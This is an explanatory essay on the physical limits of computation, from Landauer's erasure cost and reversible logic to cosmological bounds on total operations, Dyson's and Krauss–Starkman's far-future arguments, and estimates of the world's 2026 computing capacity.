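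The other experiment is more controversial. López-Suárez and colleagues (2015), in *Sub kBT micro-electromechanical irreversible logic gate*, reported using less than kT of energy to run an OR gate, whose inputs can't always be worked out from its output alone. Kish (2016), in *Comments on "Sub-kBT micro-electromechanical irreversible logic gate"*, objected that they had measured only the friction in the moving part and left out the much larger energy needed to charge the input electrode. Even if Kish is wrong, the result would not contradict Landauer's principle if the inputs remained on the electrodes after the gate ran, because no information would have been lost.

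### Computing without erasing

A NOT gate loses no information, because its input can be worked out from its output, but an AND gate loses information because three different pairs of inputs give an output of 0. The Toffoli gate avoids this loss by keeping its inputs. It takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the original bits.

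Toffoli gates can perform any computation, but they fill the memory with intermediate results. Erasing these would use as much energy as ordinary gates do. Bennett (1973) showed in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* how to get rid of them without erasing anything. Suppose a computer must check whether three bits a, b and c are all 1. One Toffoli gate writes "a AND b" into a scratch bit, and a second combines the scratch bit with c and writes the answer elsewhere. A third gate repeats the first, which returns the scratch bit to 0. The computation takes three gates instead of two, and only the inputs and the answer are left.

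Bennett's general method works the same way for a program of any length:

1. The computer runs the program and records enough about each step to be able to undo it.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory. This step is reversible because the blank memory is in a known state.
3. It runs the program backward, using the record to undo each step and clearing the record as it goes.

Bennett pointed out that the program and its input determine every entry in the computer's record of its steps, so the computer can remove the entries by running the computation backward. Erasing a record of random data, by contrast, would release heat.

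The method roughly doubles the number of steps and needs memory for a record of every step, or a billion entries for a billion-step program. In 1989 Bennett showed how to use less memory by taking more time. The computer divides the program into segments and saves a checkpoint after each one. When it has two checkpoints in a row, it can recompute the first segment backward to remove the earlier checkpoint. It then treats the two segments as one and repeats the process with longer and longer segments. Each doubling of the length takes three runs of the shorter length (two forward and one backward) and one more checkpoint. With 1,024 segments, which is ten doublings, the computer runs 3^10 = 59,049 segments, about 58 times the original 1,024. But it needs records for only one segment at a time, plus about a dozen checkpoints.

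Experiments have confirmed that reversible steps can use less energy than kT ln 2. In *Logical and thermodynamical reversibility*, Dago and Bellon (2023) performed a NOT operation on a vibrating beam by removing the hill between the hollows for half a vibration, so that the beam swung to the other side by itself. The operation took 0.34 milliseconds and 0.46 kT of work, and it succeeded in all 2,000 trials. Nearly all of the work was lost to friction with the thin air around the beam, so a better vacuum would reduce it further. They cite an earlier experiment in which a COPY operation used less than 0.01 kT.

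### What a reversible computer still has to pay for

At the end of Bennett's method, the memory contains the input and the answer. Erasing them to make room for the next problem requires up to kT ln 2 of energy per bit. The total depends on the size of the input and the answer, not on how long the computation took. For example, a program that tests a trillion possibilities can undo each failed test and keep only the possibility that worked.

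Errors are another unavoidable source of heat, because nobody can predict them. To correct an error, a computer has to find out which bit went wrong and later erase that information. If one operation in a million goes wrong at random, identifying the errors takes about 21 bits per error, most of them to specify the location. Erasing those bits gives off at least about 0.00002 kT ln 2 of heat per operation. A real error-correction scheme would normally give off much more, because it resets all of its check bits every round, including those that showed no error.

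Computers can also prevent errors, but this takes energy too. According to Gurses, a stored bit needs an energy barrier of about 30 kT to keep heat from flipping it for one second, and 71 kT to keep it stable for about the age of the universe. The computer has to hold this energy but doesn't have to dissipate it. A step that moves forward quickly and reliably does dissipate energy. If it dissipates an energy ε, it runs forward e^(ε/kT) times as often as it runs backward, so limiting reversals to one in a million requires dissipating about 14 kT. Slower switching can be just as reliable while dissipating only about kT ln 2 of heat.

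Friction and electrical resistance account for the rest of the loss, and a computer can reduce them by running more slowly. In a chip, a bit is usually a charge on a tiny capacitor. If a supply with a fixed voltage V charges a capacitor of capacitance C, half of the energy it delivers, or ½CV², turns into heat in the wires, however low their resistance R. If the supply instead raises its voltage gradually over a time t, the current is CV/t and the heat is

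I²Rt = (RC/t) × CV²

Taking twice as long therefore halves the heat per operation. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. The supply can also recover most of the charge by lowering its voltage just as slowly, but only if the circuit still has a conducting path to the capacitor. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing such circuits, notes that this path exists only if the circuit uncomputes the bit. Erasing a bit in this kind of chip therefore wastes the whole switching energy, far more than Landauer's limit.

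Chips that run slowly can make up for the lost speed by working in parallel. Two chips at half speed do the same work as one at full speed, and with adiabatic switching they give off half the heat. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that Hannah Earley, a cofounder of the chip startup Vaire Computing, had calculated exactly how the heat depends on speed, and that AI is a promising use because its computations already run in parallel. Slowing down saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak a little current all the time and more of it leaks during a slower computation.

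### The heat limit and the speed limit

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits a computer's speed according to the energy it holds, while Landauer's principle concerns the energy it gives off. A reversible device can recover the energy it needs to run fast, so, as Gurses points out, the speed limit does not set a minimum on the energy lost.

At the speeds of today's chips, the heat limit is by far the more demanding one. A gate that takes a nanosecond to flip a bit needs an average energy of only 1.7 × 10^-25 joules, about 17,000 times less than erasing a bit must release as heat at room temperature. Only gates that flip a bit in less than about 58 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) need to hold more energy than an erasure would release.

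### How far today's hardware is from the limit

Gurses's capability scale gives the energy per operation for many machines. The table compares some of them with Landauer's limit at 300 kelvins.

| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A ribosome building a protein, per bit specified | 9.3 × 10^-20 | 32 |
| Switching a minimum-width transistor (14 nm process) | 3.2 × 10^-17 | 11,000 |
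| Switching a high-performance logic gate, 2023 | 6.5 × 10^-16 | 230,000 |
| Switching a practical circuit with its wiring | 3 × 10^-15 | 1 million |
| El Capitan supercomputer, per bit of each result | 2.6 × 10^-13 | 90 million |
| ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s, per bit of each result | 0.9 | 3 × 10^20 |

El Capitan's figure is further above Landauer's limit than that of its transistors because it covers the whole machine, including memory and communication, and because each bit of a result takes many switches. The switch counts of Ho and colleagues imply roughly 8,000 to 800,000 switches for a 64-bit calculation. On that basis, the machine uses 7,000 to 700,000 times Landauer's limit per switch. Erasing only one bit at the limit for each bit of its results would take a third of a watt, compared with the 29.7 megawatts it uses.

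The energy per logic operation has fallen by a factor of about 5 × 10^11 since 1950, and Gurses attributes around five of those nearly twelve powers of ten to smaller components. It would have to fall by roughly another five powers of ten for logic gates to reach Landauer's limit.

Ordinary chips can't reach Landauer's limit just by slowing down. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, tested a silicon memory cell of the type used in most computers' main memory, counting individual electrons as they moved on and off its capacitor. The cell always released more heat than Landauer's limit, even when they erased it so slowly that speed no longer mattered. Unlike the bead in Lyon, which could rest in either of two hollows, a capacitor connected to its supply has only one resting charge. The cell can hold a 0 or a 1 only while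 a transistor keeps the charge from flowing. When that transistor turns on to start an erasure, the charge rushes toward its resting value and releases heat. Shimizu and colleagues expect the same problem in most electronics, since most circuits consist of transistors and capacitors.

Other kinds of memory could come closer to Landauer's limit. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026) describes a bit stored by a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor, that could sit in either of two places. At 4.2 kelvins, moving the vortex back and forth once took as little as four times the limit. The researchers did not erase a bit, because their method needs a force that swings steadily in both directions. Their simulations suggest erasing one would take less than ten times the limit.

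### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

Reversible chips exist, but only as prototypes. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) counts about a dozen research programs that have made test chips with adiabatic switching. It dates official support for the idea to 1984, when JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended reversible logic for saving energy. It also notes that about as much power flows into a reversible chip as into a conventional one, so the saving depends on the power supply recovering and reusing the energy.

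Vaire Computing therefore concentrated on the supply in its first chip, Ice River. The chip includes a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth, so that it can charge the logic and then recover the charge. Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had deliberately kept the logic simple, using only adders and shift registers (circuits that pass bits along a row), and that the second chip would focus on logic.

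*Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI* (Kahn, 2025) reported in May 2025 that Vaire's initial tests showed energy savings of 50%. Vaire's chip, Ice River, saved less when the company tested it in August 2025, using about 30% less energy than a regular chip for the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the adder and 1.77 for a plain array of capacitors, at 500 megahertz. If the factor compares the chip with a conventional circuit, the adder saved 29% and the capacitors 44%.

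A 30% saving would reduce a logic gate's energy from about 230,000 to 160,000 times Landauer's limit. In *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* (April 2026), Peddie described Vaire's chips as a proof of concept, not a commercial product. In its description for the AI Infra Summit, Vaire promises a route to production chips "this decade".

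## How many operations has the universe performed, and how many remain?

The Margolus–Levitin theorem sets the maximum rate of operations for a given amount of energy, whether in a one-liter computer or a galaxy. The maximum number of operations the universe could have performed so far therefore depends on how much energy its matter holds and how long that matter has existed. The future maximum is harder to calculate because it depends on how space will expand.

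### Energy times age

Lloyd began with a rough volume. Light has had a time t, the age of the universe, to reach us, so the region we can see extends roughly a distance ct and has a volume of about c³t³. Matter with an average density ρ has an energy of ρc² per cubic meter, so the region holds about ρc² × c³t³. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by the age gives the total:

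number of operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ

Multiplying the rate by the universe's full age is valid because matter keeps its energy as space expands. A proton has the same mass today as it had ten billion years ago, so a given set of galaxies could always have computed at the same rate. Lloyd used a density of 10^-27 kilograms per cubic meter and an age of ten billion years, which give about 2 × 10^119 operations. The published figure is 10^120 because the estimate ignores factors of up to about ten.

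The formula becomes simpler if the universe has its critical density, which is just enough for gravity to balance the expansion. A galaxy at a distance R moves away from us at a speed HR, where H is the Hubble constant. Setting its energy of motion equal to its gravitational energy gives a density of 3H²/8πG. The age of the universe is close to 1/H, so the density is roughly 1/Gt², and the total becomes

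number of operations ≈ t²c⁵/Għ = (t/t_P)²

Here t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds. The universe is 8.1 × 10^60 Planck times old, and the square of that is 6.5 × 10^121.

The simplified formula gives a total about 300 times larger than Lloyd's original inputs do, mostly because of the density. Its density, 1/Gt², is about 8 × 10^-26 kilograms per cubic meter, roughly 30 times the measured density of matter, while Lloyd's original density was nearly three times too low. The volume, c³t³, is also rough, because expansion has carried the most distant matter we can see much farther away than light could travel in 13.8 billion years. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues, 2024) puts the radius of the observable universe at 46 billion light-years, which makes its volume about 160 times c³t³.

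| Calculation | Operations | Power of two |
|---|---|---|
| ρc⁵t⁴/ħ with the 2002 inputs | 2 × 10^119 | 2^396 |
| ρc⁵t⁴/ħ with the measured density and an age of 13.8 billion years | 2 × 10^120 | 2^400 |
| (t/t_P)² with an age of 13.8 billion years | 6.5 × 10^121 | 2^405 |
| 2Et/πħ with the measured density and the full volume | 2 × 10^122 | 2^406 |

The largest of these figures is ten doublings above the smallest, so under all of them a 300-bit search is possible and a 500-bit search is not.

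All four figures are generous. They include dark matter, which makes up about five-sixths of all matter and may be useless for computing. They are also based on the whole mass of every particle contributing to the speed, whereas matter that stays in the form of atoms is about 50 billion times slower, which would reduce 10^120 to about 2 × 10^109. Finally, they include everything that distant galaxies could have computed up to today. Light from those galaxies takes billions of years to arrive, so only about a twentieth of the operations could have happened early enough for their results to have reached Earth.

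The early universe adds little to the total. At first most of the energy was in radiation, which loses energy as expansion stretches its waves, so a given region could compute faster closer to the Big Bang. The rate grows without limit as t, the time since the Big Bang, approaches zero. But it grows only as 1/√t, so the number of operations is finite and at most twice what the region would have performed at its final rate throughout. Lloyd also estimated the operations during inflation, a proposed burst of extremely rapid expansion in the first instant, at about 10^20, give or take twelve powers of ten. Even 10^32 is negligible compared with the total. If gravitational energy could also be used for computation, the total would double.

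### How much the universe can remember

The matter in the universe can store the most information, leaving gravity aside, when all of it has turned into radiation. The energy of radiation in a given volume grows as the fourth power of its temperature and its entropy as the third power, so the entropy grows as the energy to the power 3/4. The same relation holds between Lloyd's two totals:

number of bits ≈ (number of operations)^(3/4)

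Raising 10^120 to the power 3/4 gives 10^90 bits. With the measured density and the full volume, the maximum is closer to 5 × 10^92 bits. Reaching that maximum would heat space from 2.7 kelvins to about 24 kelvins.

The radiation in the actual universe holds less than this. Profumo and colleagues calculated that the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, has an entropy of 5.2 × 10^89 k, or 7.5 × 10^89 bits. This is close to Lloyd's figure of 10^90 only by coincidence, because he used a much smaller volume and much hotter radiation.

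If gravity can store information, the universe could hold far more bits. Under the holographic bound, a region can hold about one bit per square Planck length of its boundary, where the Planck length is the distance light travels in a Planck time. The visible region has a radius of about ct, so it could hold about (t/t_P)² ≈ 10^120 bits, which is also about the number of operations it could have performed. That would be about one operation per bit in the universe's whole history, compared with 10^30 per bit if it holds only 10^90 bits.

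Gravity adds greatly to the universe's entropy through black holes. *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) puts the present entropy of the observable universe at 3.1 × 10^104 k, nearly all of it in supermassive black holes. That is hundreds of trillions of times the entropy of the microwave background. But nobody knows how to write chosen data into a black hole and read it out again, and Lloyd noted that an exact count of gravity's bits requires a quantum theory of gravity.

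### What the total means

Lloyd's three interpretations of 10^120 rest on different assumptions. The speed limit implies that a computer made of all the matter in the universe could have performed at most 10^120 operations, but that limit is not a proven maximum for every quantum computer. Treating 10^120 as the number of operations needed to simulate the universe on a quantum computer also requires that the laws of physics, including those of gravity, allow an efficient simulation, which Lloyd thought likely.

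The disputed reading, that the universe itself has performed 10^120 operations, depends on counting an operation whenever some part of the universe changes as much as a bit does when it flips from 0 to 1. This is a sensible way to count a quantum computer's operations, but no program defines the steps in a cloud of gas. Lloyd called the definition plausible but left open whether it suits the universe as a whole. On this reading, most of what the universe computes is its own motion, as particles move and collide.

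### Dyson's argument for unlimited thought

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that thought could continue without limit. Astronomers then believed that gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe. If the expansion never stopped, space would cool toward absolute zero, and a civilization could do more thinking with each joule as the temperature fell.

Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on its material, so that it could move out of flesh and blood into something better suited to the cold. He also assumed that an exact copy of a creature at half the temperature would live at half the speed and notice no difference. Its power use would fall to a quarter, because it would do half as much each second and each bit of entropy it produced would take half as much heat to remove. Each moment of experience would therefore use half as much energy.

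The maximum power a body can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, but the rate at which a thinking creature produces heat falls only with the square. Below a certain temperature, the creature can't get rid of its heat fast enough. Dyson's solution was for a civilization to hibernate, thinking for part of the time and radiating heat all of the time, with longer and longer rests as the universe cooled.

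In Dyson's example, the temperature and the share of time spent awake both fall as t^(-3/8). The amount of experience per year is proportional to their product, t^(-3/4), so total experience grows as t^(1/4), slowly but without limit. It would double by the time the universe was 16 times as old and grow tenfold by the time it was 10,000 times as old. Power use is proportional to the share of time awake times the square of the temperature, so it falls as t^(-9/8), and the total energy used over all time is finite. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present humanity could live forever on about 6 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun radiates in a few hours.

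A civilization that lives forever also needs a growing memory, or it would have to forget its past. A digital memory made of a fixed number of atoms can't grow. Dyson suggested analog memory, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars move apart, the angle can be set more precisely, so the memory's capacity grows with the logarithm of time.

### How accelerating expansion undercuts it

In the late 1990s, two teams of astronomers studying distant exploding stars found that the universe's expansion is speeding up. Physicists call the cause dark energy. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a fixed amount of energy in every cubic meter of empty space that stays the same as the universe expands.

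In a universe with a cosmological constant, distant galaxies eventually recede so fast that light sent toward them never arrives. The cosmic event horizon is the boundary of the region that a signal sent today can ever reach. Profumo and colleagues put it at 16.7 billion light-years. About 95% of the observable universe's volume, and of its galaxies, already lies beyond it.

Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, calculated how soon expansion will cut us off from everything beyond our local supercluster of galaxies. In about 150 billion years, expansion will have stretched light from outside the supercluster more than 5,000-fold. After a little more than two trillion years, the factor will be 10^53, and even the most energetic gamma rays from outside will have wavelengths longer than the diameter of the horizon. A civilization will then have only the matter in its own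 supercluster.

The horizon also sets a minimum temperature. Just as Hawking showed that black holes radiate, Gary Gibbons and Hawking showed that a cosmic horizon does too, at a temperature

T = ħH/2πk

At the present expansion rate, the temperature of the cosmic horizon is about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvins. A computer can get colder than this only by using energy for refrigeration, so the energy needed to remove its waste heat can't fall any further.

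Both parts of Dyson's scheme then fail. The supply of energy is finite, and the energy needed for each moment of experience stops falling once the creature has cooled to the horizon temperature, so the creature can have only a finite number of moments. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson's scenario does not work if the acceleration continues.

Krauss and Starkman went further and argued that thought would be finite in any expanding universe. A hibernating civilization needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually fail. A creature with finite memory must erase old memories to make room for new ones, and erasure gives off heat. Reversible computing avoids most of the heat, but a machine with finite memory has only a finite number of states, so it would eventually repeat its computations. Dyson answered that the argument does not apply to analog computers. His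 answer is relevant only if the acceleration eventually stops.

### The energy a civilization could gather

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated a limit on future computation. They imagined machines that leave home today at nearly the speed of light and copy themselves as they go. The machines convert the matter they meet into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate almost at once, and beam the energy home. Sending radiation is better than sending matter because the expansion of the universe reduces the kinetic energy of moving matter faster than it reduces the energy of light.

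Machines that travel more than half the distance to the horizon can arrive, but by then expansion has carried them too far away to send anything back. A civilization can therefore collect energy from only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon. Expansion also weakens the radiation on its way back, by an average factor of eight according to Krauss and Starkman. Together, these limits leave at most 1/64 of the energy of the matter inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. That equals the energy from converting all the mass of 2 × 10^20 stars like the Sun.

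The calculation treats the universe as if dark energy already drove all of its expansion. Matter still makes up about 30% of the universe's energy, and correcting for this would roughly double the result.

To turn energy into bits, Krauss and Starkman used the minimum cost of erasing a bit at the horizon temperature, kT ln 2, which is 2.6 × 10^-53 joules. Dividing the energy by this cost gives

bits processed ≤ πΩc⁵/(64ħGH² ln 2) = 1.35 × 10^120

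where Ω is matter's share of the critical density. This is about 2^399, the same power of two as the usual estimate for the past.

The match is partly a coincidence of when we live. Both numbers depend on the square of a time measured in Planck times. For the past, that time is the age of the universe, and for the future it is 1/H, which dark energy will keep roughly constant. The two are about equal now, at 13.8 and 14 billion years. In a universe ten times as old, the estimate for the past would be much larger, and there would be less energy left to collect.

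Krauss and Starkman also considered leaving the energy where it is. Each machine would compute with the matter around it and send home only the answer, so the energy would not weaken on the way. A machine at a fraction x of the horizon distance can work for ln[(1 − x)/x]/H before its answer can no longer get home. At a tenth of the distance this is about 31 billion years, at a quarter it is 15 billion, and at half it is zero. If all the machines ran at maximum speed for the time they have, together they would process about a sixth of the central computer's total, or roughly 2 × 10^119 bits. The central computer does better because it can wait as long as necessary for lower temperatures.

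### What the future limit counts

The 2002 estimate for the past is a number of operations, while 1.35 × 10^120 is a number of irreversible steps, which each discard a bit. A reversible computer could take more steps for the same energy. Even a slow computer could do everything its energy allows in a universe that lasts forever. Sivanandam (2010) likewise concluded, in *A Computational Anthropic Principle*, that the rate of operations is irrelevant once the number of bits has an absolute limit.

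Errors still limit a reversible computer. With one random error in a million operations, and about 21 bits to erase for each error, an energy supply large enough for 1.35 × 10^120 erasures would last for at most about 6 × 10^124 operations, which is fewer than 16 doublings of the number of erasures. More reliable hardware would allow more operations, but a machine in contact with even faint heat cannot have an error rate of zero.

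The entropy of the horizon sets a separate limit. Like a black hole's entropy, it is proportional to the horizon's area, and Profumo and colleagues calculated it as 2.99 × 10^122 k, or about 4.3 × 10^122 bits. If the holographic bound is right, no computer of any kind could ever use more distinguishable states than that many bits can encode. Krauss and Starkman's figure is about 320 times lower because most of the energy inside the horizon could never reach the computer.

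*Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe* (2026) uses the horizon's bits to express its entropy and assumes no mechanism for storing a message there, so the horizon's ceiling does not represent storage that a civilization could fill. The lower figure is the better guide to what a civilization could do, while the higher one should hold as a limit even if the energy estimate is too pessimistic.

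Soon after the 2004 result, a reader of the blog post *Moore's Law* objected that a civilization might change the expansion itself, since turning dark energy into matter or light would alter the universe's future. Nobody knows how to do this. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) doubted that it is possible, because any change would start in one place and spread no faster than light. They added that even a small change in dark energy, which makes up most of the universe's energy, could release enough ordinary energy to be catastrophic.

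### Is it better to wait?

Erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should gather resources now and use them much later. The microwave background, now at 2.7 kelvins, will be colder than the horizon's own radiation in about 1.4 trillion years, and the temperature of space will settle at 2.67 × 10^-30 kelvins. A joule will then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it does now, and the Earth's mass could power more computation than all the matter in the observable universe could today.

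They offered this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of aliens even though the universe has had so much time to produce them. Old civilizations might be sleeping until the universe gets colder. The paper calls this aestivation, the word for animals sleeping through a hot summer.

The full factor of 10^30 is hard to achieve in practice. Cold objects radiate very slowly, and at the final temperature a civilization the size of a supercluster would need about 100 quadrillion years to get rid of the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues considered 10^-8 kelvins a more realistic working temperature, because below it errors come mainly from quantum effects and cooling no longer helps. The universe will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years. A civilization that used a supercluster's ordinary matter could then erase about 10^93 bits, a few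 hundred million times more than at today's temperature but far fewer than the 10^115 it could erase near the final temperature.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, rejected the argument because it assumes that a computer must put the entropy it produces into the cosmic background. That entropy can go into anything that is not yet at its maximum entropy, and today's universe is full of such things. A system's negentropy is the gap between its entropy and the maximum it could have. One bit of negentropy can be used to erase one bit of data, whatever the temperature of the cosmic background.

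Suppose a civilization has two blocks of metal, one at 400 kelvins and one at 200, and each takes one joule to warm by one kelvin. An engine driven by heat flowing between them can power a machine that erases bits and puts the resulting entropy into the cooler block. When both blocks have reached 300 kelvins, the machine has erased about 1.2 × 10^22 bits. All the energy is still in the blocks, so the temperature of space does not affect this number, and waiting for space to cool would not have raised it.

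Waiting pays only once the blocks are at the same temperature. The only remaining difference is then between the blocks and the sky, and if the blocks can exchange heat with the sky at a temperature T, the number of bits they can still erase is

N = (C/k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

where C is their total heat capacity and T_R is their temperature. For these blocks, N is about 2 × 10^25 with today's sky. If their heat capacity stayed the same all the way down, it would be about 2 × 10^55 at the final temperature of space. A civilization that keeps using small differences as the sky cools gains almost nothing after its first round, so it does better to wait and use the whole difference at the end.

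Bennett and colleagues are right that thermodynamics doesn't require entropy to be radiated into space. Sandberg and colleagues had already noted that an ordered reservoir could allow erasure without energy, though they expected that making one would usually take work. The multiplier of 10^30 is still correct for matter whose only remaining resource is its heat. But a civilization can use up all of today's disequilibrium without losing any of that later gain. It therefore has no reason to stay dormant now, so the proposal fails to explain why we see no sign of other civilizations.

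The gain from waiting may come later than it seems. Bennett and colleagues pointed out that a civilization could seal some of today's background radiation in a large container and use it as another reservoir for entropy. It could later reverse the process, which it could not do with radiation that had escaped into space. It would have to wait only once it ran out of matter for containers. The researchers also cautioned that their simple model leaves out features of the real universe, such as the thinning of the background radiation, so there might be no incentive to wait even then.

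A civilization could also avoid waiting for the sky to cool by dumping heat into something already colder, such as a black hole. A black hole with a billion times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-17 kelvins, so each joule of heat dumped into it allows about 4 × 10^16 times as many bit erasures as a joule radiated into space today. Gurses identifies black holes and, in the far future, the cosmic horizon as heat sinks that could let a civilization exceed the limit set by the microwave background.

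The Overcoming Bias post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* gives two more reasons to start early. A computer dissipates less energy per operation when it runs slowly, so a patient civilization should start soon and run its computers slowly. It would also have to stay active enough to notice an attack.

### If dark energy is not constant

Everything so far assumes that dark energy is a cosmological constant. Physicists describe alternatives with w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1. If w is above −1, dark energy thins out as space expands, and if w is below −1, it becomes denser. Expansion keeps accelerating as long as w stays below −1/3.

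If w is constant and slightly above −1, each civilization is still confined to a finite region with finite energy, but the horizon grows and cools without end. According to *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe*, the minimum heat for erasing a bit at the horizon's temperature then falls in inverse proportion to the universe's age. A finite supply of energy could therefore, in principle, be enough to erase an unlimited number of bits, as in Dyson's scheme. It is unclear whether any machine could keep cooling along with the horizon, and the objections about alarm clocks and waste heat would apply again.

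If w rises above −1/3 and stays there, the acceleration ends. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* (2011) notes that the distance to the event horizon is a sum over all future time, and that there is no horizon if the sum is infinite. A signal sent today would then eventually reach any galaxy. The ceiling of 3 × 10^122 would disappear, as Profumo and colleagues acknowledge.

An infinite region would not necessarily give anyone infinite energy. Krauss and Starkman argued that a single civilization could collect only a finite amount in any expanding universe. Gravity can pull in matter only from a limited region before expansion carries the rest out of reach. Radiation thins out so fast that a collector would have to start with more mass than the visible universe to gather an infinite amount. For an infinite region, the future total depends on the older, unresolved dispute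 over whether a mind could keep cooling forever.

If w is below −1, far fewer operations remain. The expansion accelerates at an increasing rate and the horizon gets hotter, so computing early is better than waiting. Krauss and Starkman found that with w at −1.2, machines spread across space could perform up to 10^10 times as many operations as a central computer, because they would not lose time moving energy.

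The universe would collapse if dark energy began to pull matter together. Dyson had already found that a collapsing universe allows only a finite amount of experience, even though everything heats up and could run faster. Lloyd's calculation for the early universe, applied in reverse, also gives a finite number of operations for the collapse. The rate of operations grows without limit near the end, but too little time remains for the total to become infinite.

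Observations have begun to test whether dark energy is constant. In March 2025 the team running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which measures the distances of millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. Combined with other observations, DESI's data fit a changing dark energy better than a constant one, by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations depending on which catalog of exploding stars the team included. Physicists usually require five to claim a discovery.

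Even a firm result would not settle the future total, because DESI measures how the universe has expanded over the past several billion years and the limits on computing depend on what happens over trillions. Dark energy could weaken for a while and then level off. By Sivanandam's estimate, the limit on bits is inversely proportional to the cosmological constant, so if dark energy leveled off at a tenth of its present density, the limit would rise only tenfold, or a little more than three doublings. The limit would disappear only if dark energy kept weakening forever.

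## How much of this total could a civilization use?

A civilization can compute only with the machines it builds and the power it supplies to them. Its budget therefore starts with the capacity of existing computers, which is far below the totals for the universe.

### The world's computers in late 2026

The fastest supercomputer on the November list from TOP500 (2026) is LineShine in Shenzhen, China, which performs 2.198 × 10^18 floating-point operations per second on 64-bit numbers. If each bit of a result counts as one elementary operation, as in Gurses's count, LineShine performs 64 times as many elementary operations, or about 1.4 × 10^20 per second. If each calculation takes 8,000 to 800,000 transistor switches, it makes 2 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^24 switches per second. All 500 machines on the list together perform 1.957 × 10^19 floating-point operations per second, about nine times LineShine's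 rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

AI chips now provide far more capacity than the supercomputers. The research group Epoch AI measures this capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip on 8-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers, and halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. Gurses gives about 10^15 calculations per second on 16-bit numbers for a chip of this generation, so one H100-equivalent is about 2 × 10^15 calculations per second on 8-bit numbers.

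Chip companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock tripled that year, so about 13.5 million of these were new. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that quarterly sales had since grown about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If 2026 as a whole follows this trend, it will add about 34 million and bring the total to 54 million. Applying the 2.6-fold annual growth in total capacity from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* to the 2025 stock gives a similar total of 53 million.

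Not every chip is installed yet, and few run at their peak speed, so 50 million is a generous round number. The conversion is then:

- 5 × 10^7 chips × 2 × 10^15 calculations per second = 10^23 calculations per second
- 10^23 calculations × 8 bits per result = 8 × 10^23 elementary operations per second
- 8 × 10^23 × 3.2 × 10^7 seconds = 2.5 × 10^31 elementary operations per year, or 2^104

This is about 600 times the rate of all the supercomputers on the TOP500 list, counted the same way.

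Counting transistor switches instead gives 120 to 12,000 per 8-bit calculation, or about 10^25 to 10^27 per second. The upper end is impossibly high, because a logic gate uses about 6.5 × 10^-16 joules per switch, so 10^27 switches per second would need about 650 gigawatts. All the world's data centers used an average of 55 gigawatts of electricity in 2025, and 55 gigawatts is enough for at most about 8.5 × 10^25 gate switches per second. The annual total is between 2^104 and about 2^111, depending on how one counts.

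The capacity of the largest AI data center is growing faster than the total. Epoch AI found that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest now. If the trend has held, the record is now somewhat over a million H100-equivalents, more than 100 times LineShine's rate in bits of results.

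### From today's data centers to the Sun

If the data centers kept their 55 gigawatts but erased bits at Landauer's limit for room temperature, they could perform

5.5 × 10^10 watts ÷ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules = 1.9 × 10^31 erasures per second

or 6 × 10^38 in a year, which is 2^129. That is 25 doublings above today's AI chips.

Humanity's total energy supply in 2025 averaged 1.9 × 10^13 watts, counting the fuel that power stations burn. Data centers accounted for only 0.7% of it. At Landauer's limit for room temperature, the whole supply would be enough to erase 2 × 10^41 bits a year, or about 2^137.

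The next source of power is sunlight. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of it and has to radiate the same amount back into space, which it can do at about 254 kelvins. Erasing a bit at that temperature takes 2.4 × 10^-21 joules, so this power allows 1.6 × 10^45 erasures a year, or 2^150. Fusion or other fuels could supply more power, but getting rid of the heat would become a problem. Gurses calculated that if a civilization added 10^19 watts, a radiator with the Earth's surface area would have to run at 769 kelvins, or about 500 °C, to shed both that heat and the absorbed sunlight. Those 10^19 watts are less than a ten-millionth of the Sun's output, so larger power budgets require machines in space.

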